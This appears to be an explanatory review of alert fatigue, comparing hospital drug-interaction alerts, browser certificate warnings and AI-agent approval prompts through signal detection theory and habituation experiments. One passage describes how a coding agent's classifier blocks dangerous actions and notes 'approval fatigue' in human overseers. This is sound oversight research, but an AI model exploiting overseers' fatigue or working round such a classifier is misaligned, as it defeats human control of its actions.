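# Alert fatigue and override rates as evidence about mandatory warnings

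## Alerts, overrides and required pauses: the basic terms

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings that deserve a response because they receive too many warnings. Most of the research on it concerns hospitals, where software checks doctors' orders and opens a warning window when it finds a possible danger. Web browsers and AI tools show similar warnings before a risky step. In all three settings, a person can usually dismiss the warning and carry on, which researchers call an override. Mandated friction is a broader term for any pause, warning or extra step that a rule or system forces on someone before a decision takes effect.

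An override may be a mistake or good judgement. The doctor may know something about the patient that the software has no record of, or the software may be wrong.

### One alert, from order to response

A doctor may prescribe tramadol, an opioid painkiller, to a patient who already takes citalopram, an antidepressant. Together the two drugs raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity in the nervous system. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes how the record system of 36 primary care practices in the Boston area handled drug pairs like this between 2009 and 2011.

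The doctor enters the tramadol order, and the software compares the new drug with the patient's active medications, using about 5,000 rules on which drugs interact. Software that checks an order or a patient's record and gives advice or warnings is called clinical decision support. If the new drug and an old one match a rule, a window opens with a drug-interaction alert, a warning that the two may be harmful together. The window shows the type of interaction, a recommendation (often to avoid using the drugs together) and a link to a longer article.

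The doctor can now cancel the order or override the alert. After cancelling, the doctor can prescribe something else. Overriding keeps the order but requires the doctor to pick a reason from a short list: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose, the patient has already tolerated the combination, there is no reasonable alternative, or "other", with a box for free text. The doctor can also order a follow-up laboratory test before the prescription goes through. The chosen reason records what the doctor intends to do and doesn't show whether any promised monitoring took place.

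*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium where overriding takes more effort. For the most serious interactions, the doctor has to type a reason and confirm it with a password. One of these interactions is between two kinds of blood thinner, a newer tablet and an injected heparin. Doctors often switch a patient from one to the other, and because the software checks seven days back and seven days ahead, the alert appears even when the patient will never have both drugs in the body at once. The doctor then types that there is no concurrent therapy and enters the password. A hospital pharmacist later reads the reason. If the two prescriptions do overlap, the pharmacist writes a recommendation in the patient's record, and phones the doctor if the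 risk could be severe.

A doctor who overrides this alert during a clean switch is right to do so, but the log will still record an override of a "very severe" warning.

The number of these windows a doctor sees depends a good deal on who wrote the rules. A committee reviewed the Boston rules, which came from commercial databases. In *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals*, pharmacists instead started from medication errors recorded between 2011 and 2013, and their first rule set covered 150 drugs.

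### The same step in a browser and in an AI agent

When someone opens a website over an encrypted connection, the browser checks the site's certificate, a digital identity document, against authorities it trusts. The check fails if an attacker between the user and the site is impersonating the site, or if the server is badly configured. Akhawe and Felt (2013) explain in *Alice in Warningland* that the browser usually cannot distinguish these cases, so it leaves the decision to the user.

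*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the warning that Google put into Chrome. The browser halts the connection and fills the page with a warning titled "Your connection is not private", which includes a sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. A bright blue button leads back to safety. The link for proceeding is dull grey and appears only after the user clicks "Advanced". If the attack is real, the person who proceeds is usually the one harmed, perhaps by charges on a stolen card or, for a dissident under a hostile government, by imprisonment.

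AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands on a computer. They brought a third kind of warning, the approval prompt, in which the agent asks a person for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming agent stopped for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this default changed in August 2026 for new sessions on several plans. Each action in those sessions now goes to an automated classifier, which blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. The agent goes back to asking the person after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session.

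| | Drug-interaction alert | Browser certificate warning | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the warning | The hospital's ordering software | The browser | The AI agent |
| Who decides | The prescribing doctor | The person browsing | The person using the agent |
| What proceeding costs | A click and a listed reason (Boston), or a typed reason and a password (Leuven) | Two clicks in the 2015 Chrome design | One approval |
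| Who bears the harm | The patient | Mostly the user | The user, and others who rely on the files or systems affected |

The table doesn't show whose decision is in question. A drug-interaction alert responds to the doctor's own order, and a certificate warning responds to the user's own choice to visit a site. With an approval prompt, the person reviews a step the agent has proposed, so they are there to catch the agent's mistake rather than their own.

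Designers of all three systems also have to decide how long an override lasts. In 2013, Firefox by default remembered a user's exception for a site permanently, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Claude Code lets users click "don't ask again" or write a standing rule that allows a whole class of commands. A standing permission spares people repeated warnings, but it also means they no longer take part in the later decisions. Standing permissions also affect the statistics, because warnings that never appear aren't counted.

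### Interruptive and passive alerts, soft and hard stops

An interruptive alert blocks the screen until the user responds. A passive alert is an icon, flag or line of text that leaves the user free to carry on. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues note in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) that users have to seek out passive alerts. The windows in Boston and Leuven are interruptive. Both hospital systems also use passive alerts for less serious interactions, which in Leuven appear as a ribbon on the ordering screen.

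Interruptive alerts differ in how hard they are to get past. A soft stop is a warning that the user can override on the spot. A hard stop is one that the user cannot override, or can get past only by involving another person. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a hard stop that lifts once the doctor has consulted a pharmacist or a medical specialist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the terms differently. There, a hard stop is any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, and a soft stop is one that the prescriber can close without deciding anything. The Boston window, which requires a reason, is a hard stop under this second definition but a soft stop under the first, since a doctor alone can get past it in seconds. The first definition is more useful for judging evidence,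 because an override rate is informative only where the user can override.

Browsers make a similar division. They show an error page with no way through when an attack is certain, and a page with a "proceed" link when the alarm might be false. Claude Code's auto mode falls between these two. Its classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, but the user can still switch out of auto mode or run the command themselves.

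Tiering means ranking warnings by severity and giving only the most severe the most forceful form. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient safety site, recommends tiering and making only severe alerts interruptive. The Boston system had three tiers. For a life-threatening interaction, the doctor had to discontinue the interacting drug to proceed, which is a hard stop. Interactions likely to cause serious injury produced the window with the list of reasons, and the rest produced a passive notice. Leuven also has three tiers, but even its most severe alert is a soft stop, though one that takes a lot of effort to override.

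Drug interactions are hard to rank by danger. Experts have not agreed on how many levels there should be or what to call them, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. The firms that supply interaction databases also have to rate each pair of drugs without knowing the patient's illness or what benefit the combination might bring.

### Override rates and the two meanings of alert fatigue

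The override rate is the share of warnings that people override. Browser researchers call the same measure the clickthrough rate. What counts as an override varies. Overriding an interruptive alert means clicking a button, but a reminder that never blocked the screen may be counted as overridden only because nothing happened afterwards. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, accepted non-response and limited response as overrides alongside outright dismissal. The rate also usually counts warnings rather than decisions, so a doctor who renews the same two drugs for the same patient four times, and overrides the warning each time, adds four overrides but may have made only one decision.

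A high override rate can come from bad warnings as easily as from tired people. The positive predictive value of a set of warnings is the share that point to a real danger. When it is very low, overriding most warnings can be sensible because most of them are false alarms. An override is appropriate if expert reviewers, applying set criteria, judge that it was right for that case.

Alert fatigue therefore has to mean something narrower than frequent overriding. The US government's eCQI Resource Center, in *Clinical decision support (CDS) alert fatigue*, defines it as what occurs when a clinician who has received too many alerts begins to override or ignore further ones "without attending to them". Anthropic's term "approval fatigue" applies the same idea to AI agents, when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Researchers have no agreed measure of alert fatigue. Ray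 and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained drop from an established baseline in how often people respond appropriately. A single override rate cannot show such a drop, because it contains no baseline and does not separate warnings that deserved a response from those that did not.

The term also covers two different mechanisms, which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues distinguish in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). The first is overload, in which a person receives more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and misses important warnings among the trivial ones. The second is habituation (often called desensitization in clinical papers), in which a person's response to a stimulus weakens because it is repeated. They may stop noticing a warning even when they have ample time to read it.

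Overload and habituation call for different remedies. If overload is the problem, a hospital should remove uninformative alerts or reduce the work around them. If habituation is the problem, it could retire old alerts or change their appearance to make them look new, and neither step requires reducing the total number. They also predict different patterns. Under overload, doctors should accept fewer alerts when each visit brings more of them. Under habituation, response to a new alert should start high and then decline month by month, even if the number of other alerts stays the same.

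Habituation and overload are seldom easy to separate in real records. A repeated alert for the same patient suggests habituation, but it also gives the doctor little new information, and Ancker and colleagues counted such repeats as a source of overload. People may also learn from experience, consciously or not, that a certain alarm is usually false and adjust to it, which overlaps with both explanations. An observer sees the same quick click in every case. Newton and colleagues therefore object to inferring fatigue, which they regard as a subjective mental state, from overrides and response times alone.

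### The question for AI systems

A principal is the person or body whose instructions an AI system follows, such as a single user, a company or a ministry. Suppose a senior official tells an AI agent to stop payments to everyone on a list, and the list is wrong. A clerk given the same instruction might notice a familiar name and ask about it. An AI system that only obeys would stop the payments just as it would if the list were right, and probably faster than a clerk would.

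Giving the system a right to refuse is of limited help. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its general-access models, does not require the model to take part in projects that it finds morally abhorrent, even when its principals direct it to. But a faulty list is not abhorrent, and the official would want to hear about it, so the system should give a warning.

If a rule required AI systems to warn the people they serve before consequential decisions and wait for an answer, would those people read the warnings and heed the ones that deserved it? They would be busy and used to getting their way. They would be more like doctors than people using a browser, because much of the harm from their mistakes would fall on others. The warning would also be more like a drug-interaction alert than an approval prompt, because it would question a decision they had made themselves.

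Several kinds of study bear on this, and they establish different things:

- Theory can work out when ignoring a warning is reasonable, given how often such warnings are right and what each kind of error costs.
- A laboratory experiment can isolate a cause, because the researcher controls how often warnings appear and how many are false, although participants may take risks in a laboratory that they would not take at home.
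- A log shows what people did with very large numbers of warnings, but not what they were thinking or whether they were right.
- Interviews can recover some of that thinking, in so far as people remember it and describe it accurately.
- A chart review, in which experts read the patients' records, can estimate how many overrides were mistakes by the reviewers' criteria.
- A randomized trial can show that a change of design altered what people did, whereas comparisons without random assignment leave other explanations open, which is why *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* treats the evidence on passive alerts with caution.
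- A field experiment in a browser can do the same with people who are risking their own data, though the researchers usually cannot tell which of the warnings marked a real attack.

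## Theory: when ignoring a warning is reasonable

Whether ignoring a warning is reasonable depends first on how often such warnings are true. When the danger is rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, applies to any person or device used to detect something. The detector takes a measurement, such as an estimate of how risky a drug combination is, and gives an alert when the measurement passes a threshold. Safe and dangerous cases overlap on this scale, so some dangerous cases fall below the threshold and some safe ones fall above it. The detector's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that do. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

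Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also sets off more false alarms. Only a better detector can reduce one kind of error without adding to the other. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, measure a detector's quality by d′, the distance between the average safe case and the average dangerous case, counted in standard deviations. (They call d′ "sensitivity" too, a word that hospital papers keep for the share of dangers caught.)

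Bayes' rule turns these quantities into the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. Among N orders, b × N are dangerous, and s × b × N of those set off an alert. The other (1 − b) × N orders are safe, and f × (1 − b) × N of them set off an alert too. N cancels out, which leaves:

positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

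Suppose doctors enter 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of the dangerous ones. If it also flags 10% of the safe orders, 9 of its 108 alerts (8%) are correct. If it flags only 1% of the safe orders, 9 of about 19 alerts (48%) are correct.

| | Original software | Same software, higher threshold | Better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe orders flagged | 10% | 1% | 1% |
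| False alerts | 99 | 10 | 10 |
| True alerts | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dangerous orders missed | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8% | 37% | 48% |

The improvement from 8% to 48% comes entirely from fewer warnings on safe orders. Catching all ten dangerous orders instead of nine would raise the original figure only from 8.3% to 9.2%.

A hospital can't get the whole improvement by raising the threshold. The middle column shows the effect of a higher threshold, on the usual assumption that the scores of safe and dangerous orders follow bell curves of equal width. False alerts fall to ten, but the software misses four dangerous orders instead of one. To have few false alerts and few misses, the software needs better information. In the Leuven case of the two blood thinners, for example, it would need data on whether both drugs will be in the patient's body at once.

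Measured positive predictive values are low too. The review *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* found values of 20% to 40% for alerts in ordering software. Bedside alarms are often worse, and *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* reports that 80% to 99% of them are false. That paper considers raising alarm thresholds as a remedy, but notes that staff would then learn later that a patient is deteriorating.

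A low false-alarm rate can still mean a lot of false alarms if the detector checks often. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for hidden road hazards and warns the driver. When its designers allowed false alarms in 1% of the time windows it checked, it gave 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. That figure comes from only about six alarms in about six minutes of such driving, but a driver would hardly put up with even a fraction of that rate.

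### When complying is worth the cost

A warning that is probably false may still deserve compliance, if the harm would be bad enough. Complying makes sense when

q × H × r > C

where q is the chance that the warning is true, H is the harm if it is, r is the share of that harm that complying averts, and C is the cost of complying. For a drug alert, C includes the doctor's time and any drawbacks of the second-choice drug. Suppose complying averts 80% of the harm. When 8% of alerts are true, complying pays only if the harm is more than about 15 times the cost. When 48% are true, 2.6 times is enough.

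The share averted, r, is easy to overlook. A doctor who keeps both drugs and orders a blood test may already prevent most of the harm, so cancelling the drug order would add little. Some override reasons on the Boston list, such as monitoring the patient or adjusting the dose, describe this kind of partial protection.

The chance q also depends on what the doctor knows about the patient. Suppose q is 8%, or odds of about 1 to 11, and the patient has taken both drugs for a year without trouble. If such a history is ten times as common when the combination is safe for the patient as when it is dangerous, the odds fall to about 1 to 110, a chance below 1%. This assumes the software hasn't already taken the history into account.

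Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much an alert can help someone who has their own evidence. If the person and the device are equally good, each with a d′ of 1, the best possible combination reaches about 1.3. If the device's d′ is only 0.5, the best combination reaches 1.08, so the person loses very little by ignoring the device and can do worse than they would have done alone if they trust it too much. But if the device's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the best combination reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing and loses a great deal by ignoring the device.

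### Reading the warning is an earlier decision

The rule for complying assumes that the person has read the warning. Reading takes time and is worthwhile only if the contents might change what the person does. Suppose the doctor needs half a minute to read an alert and can then always tell whether it is true. With 108 alerts, the doctor spends 54 minutes to find nine true ones, or six minutes for each. With 19 alerts, finding each true one takes about a minute. Spending six minutes is worthwhile if heeding the alert prevents a serious bleed. If heeding it only saves a five-minute phone call, the doctor does better to close all 108 alerts unread.

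A doctor has to decide whether to read an alert before knowing whether it is serious. If serious and trivial alerts look alike, a doctor who stops reading them because the average alert is worthless will also miss the serious ones. The theoretical case for tiering is that giving the most serious alerts a distinctive look lets the doctor decide separately whether to read those.

The eCQI Resource Center's definition of alert fatigue, which is based on overriding alerts without attending to them, would also fit a well-rested person who has worked out that reading them isn't worth the effort.

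Override rates can be high without fatigue. If nine of 108 alerts are true, a doctor who reads them all and judges each one correctly heeds nine and overrides 99, an override rate of 92%. A tired colleague who also dismisses three of the true alerts overrides 102, or 94%. The colleague lets a third of the flagged dangers through, but the two override rates differ by less than three percentage points.

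Actual override rates are often about this high. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) cites hospital figures of 88% and 89%. Good judgement may not explain all of these overrides. If 20% to 40% of alerts are true, a doctor who heeded every true alert and overrode the rest would override 60% to 80%. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different systems and a true alert doesn't always call for a changed order.

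### Herley's case against security advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied similar arithmetic to computer users in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that they are right to reject most security advice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. A common explanation had been that people choose weak passwords and click through warnings because they are lazy or don't understand the danger.

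The argument rests on the condition that following any piece of advice should take a user less effort each year than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm that a victim suffers. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would have to take each user less than one second a day.

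Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into entering their passwords. Herley took a victimization rate of 0.37% a year and again assumed ten hours of clearing up, which averages 2.22 minutes per user per year. A user who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times what the average user loses to phishing. Herley also allows 0.36 seconds a day for advice that halves the risk of phishing, but that is the limit for advice that eliminates the risk. Advice that halves the risk justifies only 0.18 seconds a day, which makes Herley's case slightly stronger.

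Herley argues that experts mistakenly compared the effort of following advice with the worst case, a victim's loss, rather than with the average user's loss. A victim's loss is 1/p times the average, where p is the share of users who become victims. For phishing, it is about 270 times the average.

Herley was harshest about browser certificate warnings. He could find no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm, and concluded that practically 100% of them were false alarms. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, so they didn't set off the warning. But Herley thought attackers avoided certificates so as not to risk the warning. If so, the warning was deterring one form of attack, a benefit that isn't counted in the share of warnings that are true. Successful warnings are also hard to find afterwards, because a user who turns back from a real attack has no loss to report.

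Herley's 2009 paper recommends retiring old advice, ranking the rest by importance and aiming it at the people most at risk, rather than dismissing all advice as useless. *More is Not the Answer* (Herley, 2016) adds that anyone who asks for more of users' time should have to show that the benefit is worth more than that time, and should find a way to save users as much time elsewhere.

### Where Herley's argument weakens

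Users need at least a rough idea of the odds to reject advice rationally. Herley thought they had one, and that they understood the actual risks better than the experts who lecture them.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested what people do when they know the exact risk. They gave online workers a simulated bank account that could hold up to $5 of real money, and told each participant the chance (1%, 20% or 50%) that a simulated hacker would empty it. Participants could reduce that risk by a stated 50% or 90% if they logged in with an extra code sent by text message. Entering the code took time, which the researchers valued at $4.97 an hour. They counted a choice as rational if it gave the participant the better return. Of the 125 people who finished the first round, 48% chose rationally, as did 58% of the 107 who finished a second.

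Participants made errors in both directions. About two-thirds of those in the lowest-risk groups took the login code in the first round, though it was never worth the trouble for them. In the highest-risk groups, where the code was always worth it, 37% turned it down. These results fit neither the view that users are lazy nor Herley's view that they are rational. However, the stakes were small, and choosing a login code differs from responding to a warning. Still, the experiment's design favored Herley's argument in one respect, because participants knew the odds, which users are rarely told outside an experiment.

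Users don't learn the odds of rare events very well from experience either. Someone who has seen 100 warnings, all false, can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of such warnings are true. If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as turning back, and turning back prevents all of it, then complying is worthwhile once more than one warning in 1,000 is true. A user would have to see about 3,000 false warnings in a row to rule that out with the same confidence. A user who has never met a real attack may therefore feel sure that the warning is worthless long before the evidence justifies it.

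The size of the harm also varies from person to person. Ten hours of clearing up may be a fair estimate for someone whose bank refunds the stolen money. H is vastly larger for a dissident whose government reads the intercepted messages, so this person should heed a warning that most people could reasonably ignore. Redmiles and colleagues illustrate the effect of such differences in a thought experiment with invented risks, where a quarter of the workers on a platform have a 20% yearly chance of being hacked and the rest have a 1% chance. Making everyone use login codes produces a net loss of $126 per 1,000 workers, but there is a net gain of $96 if only the workers who benefit overall use them.

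Whether ignoring a warning is reasonable also depends on who suffers the harm. Herley pointed out that US banks refunded almost all fraud losses, so customers had little money of their own at stake. This makes it rational for a customer to ignore the advice, but the bank still loses the money. Herley's phishing calculation avoids this problem by comparing all users' effort with the time lost by all victims. The problem matters a great deal for doctors, because a doctor who overrides an alert saves their own time and puts the patient at risk, whereas Meyer and Kuchar's calculations assume that the operator and the whole system gain and lose together. The rule for complying therefore gives the right answer only if H is the harm to the patient. A doctor who considers only the consequences for themselves will override too often, even if they are acting rationally.

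### Why senders warn too much

The sender of a warning has lopsided incentives. People may blame a software vendor if its product gives no alert and a patient dies, but when the product gives a thousand needless alerts, doctors lose the time spent dealing with them.

Signal detection theory shows where this leads. A detector's evidence is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier the measurement would be if the danger were real than if it were not. In Meyer and Kuchar's account, the best policy is to give an alert when this ratio exceeds

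((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With a base rate of 1% and a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2. If false alarms do the sender no harm, the sender's threshold is zero and its best policy is to warn about everything. An AI developer under a legal duty to warn could easily end up in this position, since a regulator would notice a missing warning much sooner than a user's wasted minute.

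The problem gets worse when many senders compete for the same person's attention. Böhme and Grossklags, in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), treat each needless interruption as a harm to all the other senders who might need that attention. They discuss a tax that would make senders pay for the attention they use. Without some such measure, warnings and advice accumulate. A study reported in PortSwigger's *Proof that bombarding users with too much* found 374 distinct recommendations in 1,264 documents of online security and privacy advice, with too little guidance on which mattered most. Herley noted in 2009 that whoever withdraws old advice bears all the downside and gets none of the benefit.

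In medicine, much of the fear of blame is fear of lawsuits. Kesselheim and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support systems could be modified* (2011), explain that vendors sharply limit changes to their alerts for fear of deleting one that would have prevented an injury. They analyse product liability law and conclude that using fewer, better-targeted warnings would not expose vendors, hospitals or doctors to a high risk of litigation. To reduce the risk further, they recommend stronger government regulation and international guidelines on which warnings matter most.

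Ridgely and Greenberg, writing a year later, agreed that a well-chosen list should reduce liability but found very little case law. One national database of jury verdicts returned 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims over drug interactions, and a second returned none. No court had yet applied product liability to computer software. They also noted that the vendors' caution could backfire, since a patient's lawyer might argue that a system with too many alerts to be useful is defective by design. In their view, nobody could say whether vendors ran a greater risk by warning too much or too little.

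Ridgely and Greenberg described a "Catch-22" for doctors. A doctor can't attend to every alert, but the software records each one the doctor dismisses, and a patient's lawyer can use that record in court. This gives doctors a reason unrelated to the patient to comply with false alerts. Ridgely and Greenberg favoured a list of clinically significant interactions that experts agree on. If the profession widely accepted such a list, it would probably become part of the legal standard of care. Doctors would then be unlikely to face new liability over the software's failure to warn about an interaction that wasn't on the list.

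## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and repeated warnings

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how many warnings are false and watch how people adjust. The classic question is whether people who have heard many false alarms will ignore a true one. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported a series of experiments on this loss of credibility. He varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and whether people could protect themselves. He also tried to restore credibility afterwards by explaining what had caused the false alarms.

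### Matching responses to an alarm's reliability

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) report in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If they expected half to be true, they answered about half. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none.

Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is usually a mistake. If nothing distinguishes one alarm from the next, they are all equally worth answering, so a person should answer either all or none of them, depending on whether catching the true alarms justifies the wasted responses. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers 25 at random, they will catch about six of the true ones, miss about 19, and waste about 19 responses.

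Matching also makes override rates harder to interpret. In the earlier example of 108 drug alerts, nine of them true, a doctor who judged every alert correctly had an override rate of 92%. A doctor who heeded nine alerts chosen at random would have the same override rate, but would catch fewer than one true alert on average. Few doctors would choose at random, but the override rate alone cannot distinguish these two doctors.

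### Acting when warned and relaxing when not warned

People can also respond too much to poor warnings. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer describes an experiment in which students did a task that resembled controlling a production line, judging a visual signal with help from a warning light. In some conditions the light carried no useful information. Meyer reports that the students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to the useless ones until the end of the experiment.

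Meyer took the results as a sign that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance, and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means relaxing when it gives none. For example, a doctor who cancels an order because of an alert is complying, while one who stops looking up drug interactions because she assumes the software would flag any problem is relying.

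An override rate measures only compliance with alerts. A hospital that removes most of its alerts may find that doctors heed more of the remaining ones, but it also needs to know whether they now assume that no alert means no danger. The alert threshold affects how much doctors trust both an alert and its absence. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, note that designers choosing a threshold have had no guidance on what users prefer, beyond an assumption that they mind false alarms and missed dangers equally.

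### Air traffic controllers who did not stop listening

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from observing people at work. Air traffic control software gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities to see whether each alert was true and whether an aircraft then changed course.

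Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. Yet air traffic controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared.

That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the radar themselves, so they don't depend on the alert to learn of a danger and can easily check a false one. For the same reason, the radar data can't show how much the alerts influenced anyone. With only five facilities to compare, a modest cry-wolf effect could also have gone unnoticed. These alerts were true about half the time, a higher rate than for most hospital alerts.

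Conflict alerts can have a much higher false alarm rate. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. Two true alerts are too few to measure a cry-wolf effect the way Wickens and colleagues did.

### Habituation in the brain and the eyes

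Habituation, unlike the cry-wolf effect, can set in even if every warning is true. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured habituation with functional MRI, which uses blood flow to estimate brain activity. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a security warning, and fell further with later exposures.

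In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people once a day for a five-day working week. In the scanner, each person saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each, while a camera tracked their eyes. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same and appeared four times a day. Another twenty were polymorphic, meaning that they had a new feature each time, such as a red background or a jiggling movement. Participants rated how serious each warning was. The researchers mixed in new pictures of ordinary software every day to tell habituation from tiredness.

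The eye tracker counted fixations, the brief stops the eyes make while viewing a picture. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition of a warning reduced the count by about a quarter of a fixation, or roughly 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. After a night without warnings, people regained 0.37, about half of that loss, so attention kept falling over the week.

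The evidence on whether recovery itself weakens over time is less clear. The brain scans showed significant recovery on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth, though a direct test for a decline found none. Vance and colleagues count the eye-tracking data as evidence that recovery shrinks from day to day, but their test statistic of 2.64 is below the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

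Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the loss of attention both within a day and across days, but did not increase overnight recovery. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier paper on five days of scanning, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded that single-session experiments are valid substitutes for longer ones.

The scanner experiments are only about attention. Their participants made no decisions except how to rate the warnings. Looking less at a warning can be harmless if someone recognizes it at a glance and always heeds it.

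### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which people had to make decisions. Students visited an app store on their own Android phones every weekday for three weeks and chose three apps a day to install and rank. The researchers secretly ran the store, which displayed the permissions each app requested before it was installed. They told students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and used a quiz to make sure they knew the list.

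The analysis covers 102 students, who saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Students whose warnings always looked the same and students whose warnings kept changing both began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the refusal rate was 55% with unchanging warnings and 76% with changing ones. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, although the statistical evidence for that is borderline.

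No app did any harm, so the students may also have learned that the warnings were false alarms, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge. This cannot easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, because both had the same harmless experience, but it could explain the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings. Habituation and the cry-wolf effect may both have contributed.

Heeding a warning was also easier in the experiment than it is in medical practice. A student who refused an app could pick another of the ten on offer that day, but a doctor who cancels a drug order has to find an alternative treatment, and the patient may do worse on it.

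Newer work suggests that the form of an interruption affects how quickly it loses its effect, and that the most effective form varies between people. *Gradual Interventions* (Meinhardt et al., 2026) compared an explicit pop-up with interventions that appear gradually, and asked participants to rate how well each worked. A gradual visual design kept its ratings longest. But highly impulsive participants rated the pop-up most effective, while the type of intervention made little difference to those with low impulsivity. These ratings may differ from what participants did.

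### Routine messages can wear down a warning nobody has seen

Habituation to one message can spread to another that looks similar. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, the workers had to click "continue" to dismiss a small window reporting their score. Half of them saw a browser security message in place of the first score window, and the rest saw it in place of the fifteenth, after dismissing 14.

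One of the security messages, a request for the user's location, looked very much like the score window. The odds of accepting it were 2.6 times as high after 14 score windows, which works out at about 46% of people instead of 25%. Acceptance of a somewhat similar message, about installing a browser extension, showed a smaller and less certain rise. Acceptance did not rise for two messages that looked quite different, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros.

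The researchers also measured how fast people moved the mouse over the message, treating faster movement as a sign of less attention. People moved faster over security messages after the 14 score windows. They didn't speed up when the fifteenth window held a picture of a yellow duck, which suggests that tiredness was not the cause. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the sorting. The reaction times are also less consistent than the decisions, because people answered the dissimilar message about saving a program somewhat faster too, even though they were no more likely to accept it.

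This means that hospitals and software companies need to count trivial windows such as confirmations and reminders as well as serious warnings, because the trivial ones may reduce the attention people give to the serious ones. The experiment also supports giving the gravest warnings a distinct look, which is one of the aims of tiering. The advantage would presumably disappear if every vendor also used that look for ordinary messages.

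### Dialogs that force people to deal with the text

A more demanding remedy is to make people do something with the key text before they can proceed. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several of these designs in *Your Attention Please*. In one, the user has to move the mouse across the text from left to right ("swipe") before the button works, and in another, the user has to retype the text.

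To create heavy habituation, the researchers paid online workers to click "yes" on as many identical pop-ups as they could in five minutes. A line in each pop-up showed how many they had dismissed. After two and a half minutes, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early. Only 14% of people with a plain pop-up followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and about six in ten never did. A high-contrast yellow-on-black design did no better, at 15%. Designs that forced people to wait or interact with the line did much better, with between 43% and 73% responding at once, and retyping worked best.

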